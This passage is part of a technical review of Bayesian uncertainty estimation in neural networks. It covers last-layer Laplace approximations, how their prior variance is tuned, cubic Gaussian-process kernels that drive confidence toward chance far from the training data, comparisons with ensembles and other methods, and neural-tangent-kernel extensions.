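The first term penalises a variance large enough to worsen predictions on images like the training data. The second rewards spreading probability evenly over the classes when the input is uniform noise. The validation images came from a random split of the test set.

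The noise in this criterion therefore differed from the noise in the main tests only in scale. Multiplying an image by 2,000 does not change its direction from the origin, so the test noise lay farther out along the same rays as the tuning images. Uniform noise also covers few directions. With pixel values between 0 and 1, two such images are typically about 41 degrees apart, whereas two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. The scaled test images are better evidence because the entropy term did not use them. With two classes, confidence on these images also fell, so the result was not confined to noise.

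The two-class MNIST result is hard to reconcile with this criterion. A mean confidence of 79.4% implies an average cross-entropy of at least −ln 0.794 = 0.23, and the entropy term can offset at most 0.25 × ln 2 = 0.17 of that. A tiny prior variance leaves the network almost unchanged, so it would have scored better if the ordinary network's validation loss was below 0.057. The loss probably was that low, because the network had 99.9% confidence and made very few errors. The two-class runs may have used a different weight or a limited range of variances.

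Two alternatives need no unfamiliar inputs. One is to maximise the likelihood of the validation labels, which amounts to dropping the entropy term. The other is to maximise the marginal likelihood, which needs no validation set at all. Under the Laplace approximation with fixed μ, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is

constant − ‖μ‖² / (2σ0²) − ½ Σ ln(1 + σ0²λ_i),

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the curvature matrix H. The first variable term favours a prior wide enough for the trained weights, and the second penalises a prior much wider than the data require.

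These criteria can behave very differently in the example network with n = 1,000 and the extra unit ReLU(x − 2). Validation points drawn from the two training locations never activate that unit.

| Criterion | Chosen σ0² | Far-away confidence for positive x |
|---|---|---|
| Validation likelihood | Towards 0 | Towards 1 |
| Marginal likelihood | 4.84 | 0.83 |
| Validation loss and entropy on noise at x = 5 | As large as allowed | Towards 0.5 |

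Over the whole range of prior variances, the validation loss changes by about one millionth, while confidence far from the data ranges from 1 to 0.5. The validation likelihood is therefore almost no help in choosing the prior variance.

The marginal likelihood has a clear maximum, but because of the two weights that the data determine, whose mean square is 4.83. The extra unit contributes nothing to the formula, since its weight and curvature are both zero. The confidence of 0.83 far from the data therefore results from the size of the other weights. The entropy criterion responds to the extra unit only because noise at x = 5 activates it. With noise between −2 and 2, the entropy would barely depend on σ0² either.

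### Computing time

Kristiadi and colleagues also timed the methods. The table gives seconds for fitting each posterior and for predicting the whole test set.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting, last layer | 1.8 | 23.0 | 33.7 | 23.1 |
| Fitting, all layers, diagonal | 1.3 | 22.9 | 33.6 | 23.0 |
| Fitting, all layers, Kronecker | 4.3 | 78.1 | 115.1 | 78.6 |
| Predicting, MAP | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
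| Predicting, last layer | 0.9 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Predicting, all layers, diagonal | 7.3 | 100.0 | 260.6 | 100.4 |
| Predicting, all layers, Kronecker | 21.5 | 151.0 | 392.8 | 151.7 |

The diagonal approximation is as quick to fit as the last-layer one but takes longer to make predictions. Both approximations over all layers run 20 sampled networks for every input. On CIFAR-10, 20 runs of the ordinary network would take only about 24 seconds, so most of the prediction time probably went into sampling the weights.

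### Comparisons with ensembles and other baselines

A year later, *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* compared the last-layer method with stronger baselines. One was a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points. Another was SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights the network passes through late in training.

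Eschenhagen and colleagues also tuned the prior variance differently, choosing the largest value that kept mean confidence on validation images above a threshold just below the network's accuracy. This method needs no noise images and directly limits underconfidence.

The table shows their results for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 94.8%. The last three columns give mean confidence on unfamiliar images, followed by the AUROC.

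| Method | CIFAR-10 test images | SVHN | LSUN (rooms) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 97.2 | 77.5 / 91.7 | 71.7 / 94.3 | 79.2 / 90.0 |
| SWAG | 95.1 | 69.3 / 91.6 | 62.2 / 94.0 | 73.0 / 88.2 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 94.1 | 60.5 / 93.6 | 54.5 / 95.4 | 64.8 / 90.8 |
| Ensemble of five | 96.1 | 62.8 / 95.4 | 59.2 / 96.0 | 70.7 / 91.3 |
| Ensemble with last-layer Laplace | 93.8 | 52.3 / 96.2 | 48.3 / 96.9 | 61.2 / 92.0 |

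The last-layer method's mean confidence on test images was within a point of the network's accuracy, partly because it was tuned for that. The method can therefore avoid underconfidence. It was less confident than the ensemble on all three unfamiliar collections, but the ensemble separated them from the test images slightly better. The difference on SVHN is uncertain because the last-layer AUROC has a standard error of 1.1 points. Adding a last-layer Gaussian to each member of the ensemble gave the best separation.

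On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, last-layer Laplace outperformed the ensemble in both log-likelihood and ECE. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, it improved the ordinary network's calibration, especially under severe corruption. Under mild corruption, the plain ensemble was better calibrated than either Laplace method. Eschenhagen and colleagues suggest that the ensemble was already well calibrated there, so lowering its confidence further made it underconfident.

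Predicting the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.14 seconds with last-layer Laplace and the probit formula, about the same as with the ordinary network. It took 3.80 seconds with the ensemble and 21.90 seconds with SWAG. Fitting last-layer Laplace took 43 seconds, including choosing the prior variance.

In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still treat deep ensembles as the standard for judging other methods, but they add that the advantage of ensembles narrows once the members are properly calibrated. Calibration also matters for last-layer Laplace, because part of its gain over an uncalibrated network could come simply from lower confidence. Temperature scaling is the natural control. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Kristiadi and colleagues, it raised the AUROC against house numbers from 95.8% to 96.1%, half the improvement from the last-layer Gaussian.

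In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) trained a six-layer transformer to infer a rule of modular arithmetic from worked examples in its input. They measured its epistemic uncertainty with last-layer Laplace and with a variational Gaussian over all the weights. With few training tasks, epistemic uncertainty made up most of the total uncertainty. It dropped sharply at 256 and 512 tasks, where the model also began to solve tasks it had never seen.

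Random labels in the worked examples also increased epistemic uncertainty, and the increase was larger with last-layer Laplace. The measure therefore followed the model's ability to generalise, but it did not cleanly separate missing knowledge from noisy examples, since label noise normally counts as aleatoric uncertainty.

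## What it takes for confidence to fall to chance level

With a Gaussian over the last layer, the mean logit and its standard deviation grow at the same rate, so confidence far from the data settles at a constant that can be well above chance. To bring it down to chance level, the standard deviation must outgrow the mean. Suppose that along a ray the mean logit grows like aδ and its variance like bδ^q. For large δ, the probit formula then gives

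|z(δx)| ≈ |a| δ^(1 − q/2) / √((π/8) b).

The corrected logit approaches a constant when q = 2. It shrinks to zero, and two-class confidence falls to one half, only when q is greater than 2.

A Laplace approximation over a finite last layer cannot make confidence fall to chance level. Far out along the ray δx, the layer's features are δUx + c, so the variance (δUx + c)ᵀΣ(δUx + c) is quadratic in δ. A wider prior raises the leading coefficient b but leaves the exponent q at 2.

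Infinitely many features are not enough either. The first-order arc-cosine kernel, which Kristiadi and colleagues discuss in their infinite-feature paper, describes an infinitely wide ReLU layer with random weights, but its variance also grows only quadratically. Each unit's hinge (the boundary where its output starts to rise from zero) passes through the origin, so moving an input straight outwards activates no new units. The variance can grow faster only if new units keep activating as the input moves outwards.

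### Hinges along the whole line

Take a single input x ≥ 0 and M units that output ReLU(x − c_i), with hinges c_i spaced evenly from 0 to C. Give each unit's output weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ²C/M. The variance of the weighted sum at x is

σ² (C/M) Σ ReLU(x − c_i)², summed over the M units.

As M grows, the sum becomes an integral. Units with hinges beyond x output zero, so for any x below C the variance tends to

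σ² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = σ²x³/3.

The variance grows cubically because the number of active units rises in proportion to x and the average contribution of each rises in proportion to x². Beyond C, no new units become active, and the variance becomes σ²(Cx² − C²x + C³/3), which is quadratic again. With σ² = 1 and C = 10, the variance at x = 100 is 90,333, compared with 333,333 if the hinges continue indefinitely.

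Letting C go to infinity gives a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The covariance between its values at x and x′ is the cubic spline kernel, which equals σ²(x²x′/2 − x³/6) for 0 ≤ x ≤ x′.

The slope of the function at x is the sum of the weights of all active units, so it follows a random walk as x increases. Its variance is σ²x, which grows at a rate set by the kernel variance σ².

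Kristiadi and colleagues add a mirror-image set of units for negative inputs, which makes the variance σ²|x|³/3. For an input with N coordinates they average the one-dimensional kernels:

k(x, x) = σ²(|x_1|³ + … + |x_N|³) / (3N)

They chose an average because a product would be zero whenever any coordinate was zero. Multiplying x by δ multiplies this variance by δ³.

### Adding the process to a trained network

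The method adds an independent draw from this process to each logit of a trained network that already has a Gaussian over its weights, and the network does not need to be retrained. The process has mean zero, so the mean logits do not change, but each logit's variance rises from v(x) to v(x) + k(x, x).

Kristiadi and colleagues prove in Theorem 4 that for a ReLU network with K classes and any nonzero input x, the probability of each class at δx tends to 1/K as δ grows. The theorem assumes the linearised network and the generalised probit formula. The result holds because each mean logit grows at most like δ, while the formula divides it by a factor that grows like δ^(3/2), so all the corrected logits shrink to zero.

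The conclusion also holds without either approximation. For any fixed weights, a ReLU network's logits grow at most in proportion to δ, while the draws from the process grow like δ^(3/2). Far enough from the data, the class with the largest draw therefore has the largest logit, and by symmetry each class has probability 1/K of being that class.

The table uses the two-unit example network again, with n = 1,000 training points at each location. Without the process, the network's confidence is 0.900 at x = 1 and approaches 1 − 3.6 × 10^−15.

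| Input x | σ² = 1 | σ² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.887 | 0.899 |
| 2 | 0.955 | 0.987 |
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.999998 |
| 100 | 0.647 | 0.997 |
| 1,000 | 0.548 | 0.872 |
| 10,000 | 0.515 | 0.647 |

With σ² = 1, confidence rises to a peak of 0.958 at x = 2.48 and then falls slowly. At large x, the corrected logit is about 6.07/√x, so x must quadruple to halve it. With σ² = 0.01, the network keeps its calibrated confidence at x = 1, but the decline happens about a hundred times farther out.

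### The assumption that the data lie near the origin

The limit does not depend on where the training data are. Kristiadi and colleagues need the data to be near the origin for a separate claim, Proposition 2, that adding the process without updating it on the data approximates full Bayesian inference. If the kernel is nearly zero at every training point, updating the process on the data would barely change it.

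The error estimates in Lemma 1 and Proposition 2 are too small. Lemma 1 assumes that every input has a squared length of at most ε, with ε below 1, and concludes that the kernel is of order ε³. The proof takes each coordinate to be at most ε, but the assumption allows coordinates as large as √ε, so the correct order is ε^(3/2). For ε = 0.01, that is 0.001 instead of 0.000001. Proposition 2 then puts the error in the posterior mean at order ε⁶ because its proof multiplies two errors of order ε³. Small errors in the factors of a product add, so the error in the posterior mean is also of order ε^(3/2).

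The estimate also requires inverting the covariance matrix of the logits at the training points. With 512 last-layer features and 50,000 training images, this matrix has rank at most 512 for a single logit, so it has no inverse. The effect of the process near the data therefore has to be measured.

### A prior about unseen regions

One objection to the method is that the training data do not affect the cubic term. The term depends only on where an input lies relative to the origin, and it would produce the same limit for an ordinary network with a single setting of the weights. In the example at x = 100 with σ² = 1, the last-layer posterior contributes only 111 of the total variance of 333,444, and the confidence would still be 0.647 without it.

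The term depends on direction as well as distance. In an image with 3,072 pixel values, changing one value adds about 55 times as much variance as a change of the same length spread evenly over all of them.

The reply is that any prediction far from the training data rests on an assumption, and the purpose of a prior is to supply one. With uncertain last-layer weights, the assumption is that the logit's slope never changes beyond the last hinge, whereas the process allows the slope to drift. With σ² = 1, the standard deviation of the drift reaches 2.20, the example network's own slope, at x = 4.8, so by that point the trend in the training data could plausibly have reversed.

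Full inference would still update this prior. In the example, skipping that update distorts confidence near the data but has little effect far away. If g is the process, the logit at x equals x times the logit at 1, plus g(x) − x g(1). With a flat prior on the last layer, the data at x = 1 provide information only about the logit there, so for x ≥ 1 the process adds a variance of σ²x(x − 1)²/3 instead of σ²x³/3. This variance is zero at x = 1, which restores the confidence of 0.900. The update raises confidence from 0.955 to 0.980 at x = 2, and from 0.647 to 0.649 at x = 100.

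A reasonable prior can still be wrong about a particular problem. The process would push the freezing-point classifier towards one half at 2,000 °C.

### Kernels on the hidden layers

Near the data the cubic term is small, so it does little to lower confidence on ordinary unfamiliar images. An image can be close to the training images in pixel values and still produce unusual features, so Kristiadi and colleagues also apply the kernel to the outputs of each hidden layer, standardised with their training-set mean and standard deviation. This version does depend on the training data, because training shaped the features.

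Kristiadi and colleagues chose each layer's kernel variance in two ways. One maximises the likelihood of the validation labels, and the other also rewards uniform class predictions on smoothed noise images. For CIFAR-10, the kernel variance at the input was 0.0036 with the likelihood alone and 47 with the noise term, about 13,000 times larger. When they replaced the noise with photographs from ImageNet, it was 0.024. As with the prior variance of the last layer, familiar images provide little information about how fast confidence should fall far from the training data.

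### Results far from the data and near it

On scaled-up test images, the confidence of the last-layer Laplace approximation levelled off above chance, most clearly on MNIST. Adding the process brought it down to chance level. Kristiadi and colleagues also added the process to three other Bayesian methods and tested them on uniform noise multiplied by 2,000. The table gives mean confidence in percent.

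| Base method | CIFAR-10, base | CIFAR-10, with process | SVHN, base | SVHN, with process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace over all layers, Kronecker | 64.5 | 29.9 | 63.4 | 27.5 |
| SWAG | 63.5 | 29.3 | 50.2 | 27.5 |
| Deep kernel learning | 46.4 | 22.0 | 49.1 | 22.1 |

These values are closer to chance level than they look. Each prediction averages only 10 draws, so mean confidence would be 27.5% even if all ten classes were equally likely.

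The kernel on the input probably contributed little to this result. Every kernel variance in this test was 10^−10, so the input kernel adds a variance of only about 0.07 to each logit at that distance, or about 4 if the pixel values are standardised first. The kernels on the hidden layers must have produced most of the effect.

Within the normal pixel range, the benefit depended on the dataset. The next table gives the AUROC, in percent, for separating familiar from unfamiliar images.

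| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Last-layer Laplace | Process, tuned on likelihood | Process, tuned with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and handwritten letters | 94.2 | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| MNIST and clothing | 96.8 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| MNIST and uniform noise | 84.6 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10 and clothing | 94.7 | 94.7 | 97.4 |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 96.3 | 96.2 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 88.0 | 87.9 | 87.0 |
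| CIFAR-100 and house numbers | 80.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 |

The process helped most with images that look nothing like the training set, but it did not help distinguish one dataset of colour photographs from another.

Tuning with noise also made the networks underconfident on familiar images. On CIFAR-10, mean confidence was 93.4% with last-layer Laplace alone, 93.1% after tuning on likelihood and 85.9% after tuning with noise, while accuracy stayed near 94.3%. On CIFAR-100, tuning with noise lowered mean confidence to 62.8%, about 14 points below accuracy. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute the trade-off to using one kernel variance per layer, which cannot be both high for unfamiliar images and low for familiar images close to them.

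In regression, where the prediction is a number with an error bar, the process came closer to its intended behaviour. On a dataset of house prices, it raised the last-layer method's average error bar only from 0.405 to 0.407 on familiar inputs, but from 823 to 2,504 on noise multiplied by 2,000.

### Guarantees without a distribution over the weights

Two other methods give low confidence far away with a single setting of the weights. One is the density-weighted average of Meinke and Hein, which pulls the softmax towards equal probabilities wherever an input is probably unfamiliar. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally common, every class probability satisfies

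p_k(x) ≤ (1/K) (1 + (K − 1) p_in(x) / p_out(x)),

where p_in and p_out are the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Their theorem turns this into an explicit distance beyond which confidence is within a chosen margin of 1/K. For a simple case, let each density be a single Gaussian in two dimensions with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 2. With ten classes, no class probability exceeds 0.11 at any distance beyond 3.96.

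The same densities also give a bound for a whole ball of inputs, which combines the highest possible value of p_in in the ball with the lowest possible value of p_out. Meinke and Hein used this bound to find balls around 200 uniform noise images in which their own model's confidence cannot exceed 1.1 times chance level. They then searched those balls for images on which other methods' confidence exceeded the median for test images. On CIFAR-10, they found one in every ball for an ordinary network, a deep ensemble and Outlier Exposure. For ACET, they found none on CIFAR-10 but found one in 3.5% of the balls on CIFAR-100. The balls are centred on noise within the normal pixel range, where a last-layer Gaussian gives no comparable protection.

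Meinke and Hein trained the classifier jointly with the two density models, each a mixture of 100 Gaussians, and used a large collection of web images as unfamiliar data. Test error rose from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100. Their theorem holds for any classifier, so someone could fit the densities around an already trained network and keep the guarantee. The AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 was 94.2%, compared with 87.3% for an ordinary network and 95.3% for Outlier Exposure. This suggests that training on unfamiliar images accounts for the gain near the data.

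Rashid and colleagues add a class for unfamiliar inputs and compute its logit from squared features:

z_extra(x) = w_1φ_1(x)² + … + w_dφ_d(x)² + b, with every w_j positive.

Far out along a ray, the extra class's logit grows like δ², while the others grow like δ. Under a mild condition on the network, the extra class therefore eventually has the largest logit along the ray through almost any input. In the example network with both weights equal to 0.5 and b = −5, it overtakes class 1 at x = 6.05, but at x = 4 class 1 still has a probability of 0.997.

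Adding the extra class leaves the ratios between the original classes' probabilities the same as in the ordinary network, so confidence does not become uniform across those classes. Ignoring the extra class and renormalising the rest restores the ordinary network's certainty.

At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, the method accepted none of the noise inputs scaled up by a factor of 10,000, on all five datasets. An extra class with an ordinary linear logit was unreliable on this noise. On CIFAR-10 it accepted 20% on average, with a standard error of 20 points over five runs, as would happen if one run accepted all the noise and the other four accepted none. On ordinary unfamiliar images, the two kinds of extra class performed about equally well, accepting 6.0% and 5.7%, against 51.1% for a standard network. Squaring the features fixes the behaviour far from the training data,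 and training on 300,000 unfamiliar images accounts for the improvement on ordinary unfamiliar images.

Training from scratch with the squared extra class lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 93.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.3% to 71.9% on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning a trained network kept accuracy within half a percentage point on both datasets, but the share of ordinary unfamiliar images wrongly accepted on CIFAR-10 rose to 12.0%.

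| | Far-away guarantee | Unfamiliar data needed | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic Gaussian process | 1/K for every class, in the limit | Only for one way of tuning | None |
| Density-weighted average | Close to 1/K beyond a known distance | Yes | Joint training, though the guarantee does not need it |
| Extra class with squared features | The extra class wins, in the limit | Yes | From scratch or fine-tuning |

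Rashid and colleagues criticise the cubic process for treating detection of nearby unfamiliar data as "more of an afterthought". The CIFAR results support this criticism, but much of the advantage that both alternatives show there comes from training on unfamiliar images, which the cubic process does not require.

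## The uncertainty that a last-layer posterior leaves out

A last-layer posterior holds the features fixed, so it leaves out other settings of the earlier weights that would fit the data equally well. Two papers disagree about how much this matters. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026) argues that last-layer methods underestimate epistemic uncertainty because they ignore the earlier layers. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features, and hardly at all from the features themselves.

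For the linearised network, including the earlier layers provably never lowers the variance of a prediction, but the proof does not give the size of any increase.

### Splitting the kernel

The linearised network is linear in its weights, so it acts as a Bayesian linear model whose "features" are the derivatives of the logit with respect to every weight. For the last layer's weights, these derivatives are the ordinary features φ(x). Write h(x) for the derivatives with respect to all the earlier weights. If every weight has the same prior variance, the prior covariance between the logits at two inputs is proportional to

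k(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) + h(x)ᵀh(x′).

The whole sum is the neural tangent kernel, and the first term alone is the conjugate kernel. *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* (Fan and Wang, 2020) defines both for finite-width networks, so the split does not depend on an infinite-width limit. A posterior over the whole linearised network uses the full sum, while a last-layer posterior uses only the first term.

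The second term is positive semi-definite because, for any inputs x_i and coefficients a_i, the sum of a_i a_j h(x_i)ᵀh(x_j) over all pairs equals ‖Σ a_i h(x_i)‖², which is never negative.

*Tensor Programs II* (2020) splits the kernel further, into one term for each weight matrix and each vector of offsets. The derivative of the logit with respect to a weight matrix is the outer product of the layer's input and the sensitivity of the logit to the layer's weighted sums. For a pair of network inputs, each weight matrix therefore contributes the inner product of the two layer inputs multiplied by the inner product of the two sensitivities. The terms for earlier layers compare network inputs by how those layers represent them, while the conjugate kernel compares only the final features.

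In *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) found the same term missing from ensembles of very wide networks trained on squared error. If only the last layer is trained, starting from random weights, each network is an exact draw from the posterior with the conjugate kernel. This is no longer true if every layer is trained, because the network learns according to the full kernel but its random starting function has only the conjugate kernel as its covariance.

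He et al. restore the missing variance by adding to each network a fixed random function with covariance h(x)ᵀh(x′). In the infinite-width limit, each trained network is then a draw from the posterior with the full kernel.

### Why the extra term cannot lower the variance

In a Gaussian process, the posterior variance at x is the smallest mean squared error that any linear predictor of f(x) can achieve from the noisy observations y_i. A predictor with coefficients c_i has the error

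Q(c) = E[(f(x) − Σ c_i y_i)²] = aᵀKa + Σ s_i²c_i²,

where a is the vector (1, −c_1, …, −c_n), K is the matrix of prior covariances between x and the training points, and s_i² is the noise variance of observation i. In a Laplace approximation for two classes, 1/(p_i(1 − p_i)) takes the place of s_i².

Switching from the conjugate kernel to the full kernel adds a second positive semi-definite matrix to K, which adds a nonnegative amount to Q(c) for every c, so the minimum cannot fall. The two variances are equal only if the best coefficients for the full kernel also reproduce the earlier-layer derivatives at x, so that h(x) = Σ c_i h(x_i).

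The same result follows from the joint Gaussian over the weights. Freezing the earlier layers means conditioning this Gaussian on their trained values, and conditioning never raises the variance of a Gaussian quantity. Since the mean logit is the same in both cases, two-class confidence under the probit formula is never higher with the full posterior than with the last-layer posterior.

The inequality assumes the same trained network, prior variance and noise, as well as exact covariances. It does not contradict the CIFAR-10 experiment of Kristiadi and colleagues, in which the last-layer method was much less confident on scaled noise than the approximations over all layers. They tuned the prior variance separately for each method, approximated the covariance and sampled from the original network instead of the linearised one.

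### Making a first-layer weight uncertain

In the two-unit example network, the logit for positive x is uvx, with an input weight u = 1 and a final-layer weight v = 2.20. The derivative at x = 1 is 1 with respect to v and 2.20 with respect to u. With n = 10 training points at each location, the curvature matrix for (v, u) is

0.9 × [ 1, 2.20 ; 2.20, 4.83 ].

This matrix is singular, because the data fix only the product uv. With a prior precision of 0.9, the variance of the logit at x = 1 is

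- 1 / (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.56 if only v is uncertain, and
- 5.83 / (0.9 + 0.9 × 5.83) = 0.95 if both weights are uncertain,

where 5.83 is 1² + 2.20². The next table gives the variance for several prior precisions, with the trained weights held fixed, and the confidence that the probit formula gives far from the data.

| Prior precision | Variance, last layer | Variance, both layers | Far-away confidence, last layer | Far-away confidence, both layers |
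|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.99998 | 0.996 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| 0.09 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 0.970 | 0.966 |
| Towards 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.965 | 0.965 |

The first-layer weight makes the most difference when the prior is tight, and none in the limit of a flat prior.

A wider prior on the last layer would have the same effect in this example. With a prior precision of 0.154 instead of 0.9, the last-layer posterior has the same variance as the two-layer posterior at every x. The two posteriors then make identical predictions, so a comparison that tunes each method's prior separately might show no difference between them.

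Treating the earlier layers' weights as uncertain does not bring confidence far from the training data down to chance level either. At any network depth, the derivatives of the logit with respect to the weights grow at most linearly with distance, so the variance under the full linearised posterior grows only quadratically, as it does under the last-layer posterior.

### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

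The variance φᵀΣφ of a last-layer posterior depends on an input only through its features φ. In a failure called feature collapse, an unfamiliar input has the same features as a familiar one, so it receives the same confidence whatever the prior variance.

We can see this in the example network by adding a second input coordinate t that is 0 at every training point. Weight decay leaves the weights on t at zero, so the network ignores t, and the input (1, t) has the same features for every t. But the logit's derivative with respect to the first unit's weight on t is 2.20t, and the data do not constrain that weight. With n = 1,000 and a prior precision of 0.9, the uncertainty in that weight adds 5.36t² to the logit's variance under the full linearised posterior.

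| Second coordinate t | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, last layer | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Confidence, all layers | 0.900 | 0.777 | 0.574 | 0.538 |

No prior on the last layer could reproduce the second row. Whether the lower confidence is right depends on whether t affects the label, and the training data provide no information about that.

Researchers often look for feature collapse by measuring neural collapse, a related effect late in training in which the features of all the training examples in a class converge towards a single point. In *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) measured neural collapse in each layer by dividing the variance of the features within classes by their total variance. They treated a layer as collapsed if this ratio was below 0.2.

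In a 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio fell below 0.2 before the final layer. A classifier that assigned each image to the nearest class mean separated the classes about as well at some intermediate layers that had not collapsed as at the final layer. Spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value during training, delayed the collapse until the last layer.

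Jimenez and Katzfuss then tested whether features from an intermediate layer were better for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks on a mixture of clear and ambiguous handwritten digits, fitted a Gaussian to the features of each class, and used the resulting density to separate digits from pictures of clothing. For VGG-16, a network without residual connections, the AUROC was 0.93 with the final features and 1.0 with intermediate ones. For an 18-layer ResNet, it was 0.99 with both, so the final features do not always lose the relevant information.

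They also fitted a linear classifier to the intermediate features of a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and applied a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation to the classifier. The ECE fell from 2.3% to 0.5%, and accuracy from 96.0% to 95.8%. They compared this only with the ordinary network, so the result does not separate the effect of using an earlier layer's features from that of the Laplace approximation.

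*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) notes that collapse can extend across several of the final layers, so moving back by one layer may not avoid the problem.

Neural collapse alone does not necessarily make a last-layer posterior overconfident. If the training features of ten classes shrink to exactly ten points, they span at most ten directions. In a layer with 512 features, at least 502 directions then keep the full prior variance, so an unfamiliar input whose features point along them gets a large logit variance. The posterior becomes overconfident when the features of unfamiliar inputs also lie close to the class means, and a measure based only on training images cannot detect this.

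The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that adding a loss that forces each class's features together made detection of unfamiliar inputs worse. But the paper's own detector, which performed better, scales the features to a fixed length, and this is also thought to bring on neural collapse early.

### Solutions that a linearised network cannot reach

Linearisation keeps only the first-order effect of each weight, so it describes networks close to the trained one. If a hidden unit is off for some input, small changes to its weights don't affect the logit there, so the unit adds nothing to the variance, even if another training run could easily have produced a unit that is on.

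Suppose two networks each add a third unit to the original two. In the first network, the third unit outputs ReLU(−x − 2). In the second, it outputs ReLU(x − 2) and has a final-layer weight of −4.39. Neither third unit is on at x = 1 or x = −1, so the networks fit the training data equally well. Without weight decay, training would leave both third units unchanged.

At x = 5, the first network has a logit of 10.99 and gives class 1 a probability of 0.99998, while the second has a logit of −2.20 and gives class 1 a probability of 0.10. The average of the two probabilities is 0.55, and it tends to one half as x grows because the networks predict opposite classes. Yet with n = 1,000 and a prior precision of 0.9, the full linearised posterior around the first network still gives a confidence of 0.99997 at x = 5. The first network's third unit is off for every positive x, so uncertainty in that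 unit's weights doesn't affect the prediction there.

The two networks are separate solutions, or modes, with different features, and a Gaussian centred on one of them does not represent the other. Deep ensembles can include both, as can the mixture of last-layer Gaussians proposed by Eschenhagen and colleagues. Fort and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, suggest that ensembles perform well because their members explore functionally different modes.

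### Projecting the earlier layers onto the last-layer features

The exact full posterior takes too much computation for large networks, because it requires a matrix with either one row per training point or one row per weight. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues approximate it using a matrix the size of the last layer. They assume that the earlier-layer derivatives are roughly a linear function of the last-layer features, h(x) ≈ Aφ(x).

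1. Train the network and compute φ(x_i) and h(x_i) for the training points, or for a random subset.
2. Find the matrix A that minimises the sum of ‖h(x_i) − Aφ(x_i)‖² over these points.
3. Compute I + AᵀA, which has one row per feature, and factor it as LLᵀ, where L is lower triangular.
4. Replace the features φ(x) with Lᵀφ(x) and fit an ordinary Bayesian last layer to them.

The mean prediction remains that of the trained network. If H is the curvature matrix of the last layer, the variance becomes

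φᵀ(H + (I + AᵀA)⁻¹/σ0²)⁻¹φ.

A standard last layer has I where this method has (I + AᵀA)⁻¹, so the method is a last-layer posterior with prior covariance σ0²(I + AᵀA) instead of σ0²I. In the two-weight example, A is 2.20 for the first unit, and the variance at x = 1 is 1/(0.9 + 0.9/5.83) = 0.95. This equals the full posterior's variance because h(x) is exactly 2.20 times the feature at every positive x.

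Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove that the variance is never lower than that of a standard last layer with the same prior variance and noise (Theorem 3.3). This is because AᵀA is positive semi-definite, so the new prior covariance is at least as large as the old one in every direction. A wider prior cannot reduce the posterior variance.

This argument works for any matrix A, including a random one, so the theorem guarantees more variance but does not show that the extra variance resembles the full posterior's. A separate result bounds the difference between the two in terms of the errors in h(x) ≈ Aφ(x) at the training points and at the test points.

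The method is fitted using only the training errors, which can be misleading. For the second coordinate t, the derivative with respect to its weight is zero at every training point, so the projection reproduces all the training derivatives exactly. At (1, 5) it still predicts a derivative of zero, but the true value is 11. The method's confidence there is 0.900, the same as a standard last layer's, compared with 0.574 for the full posterior. Because the variance still depends only on φ(x), the projection cannot correct feature collapse.

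Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues support the approximation by showing that a few large eigenvalues account for most of the full kernel on their training data. The projection would be exact at the training points if the kernel matrix had no more nonzero eigenvalues than there are last-layer features, and those features were linearly independent on the training data. The researchers acknowledge that rapidly shrinking eigenvalues alone do not show that the last-layer features capture the important directions.

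The least-squares formula for A also requires linearly independent features, a condition that fails if a unit is off for the whole training set or if the features of each class have fully collapsed. For image classification, an added ridge penalty keeps the entries of A small and ensures that a solution exists. However, any direction absent from the training features gets no extra variance and keeps its original prior variance σ0².

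Far out along a ray, confidence levels off at a constant, as with any last-layer Gaussian. For two classes, this constant is no higher than with a standard last layer. The new prior also has limited influence on directions that the data determine. When H is invertible, the variance cannot exceed φᵀH⁻¹φ, the variance of a standard last layer under a flat prior, however large A is. In the example network with n = 10, confidence far from the data therefore cannot fall below 0.965.

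The next table compares how inference scales with the number of training points n, last-layer features d and total weights p, and with the size k of a random subset of the training points.

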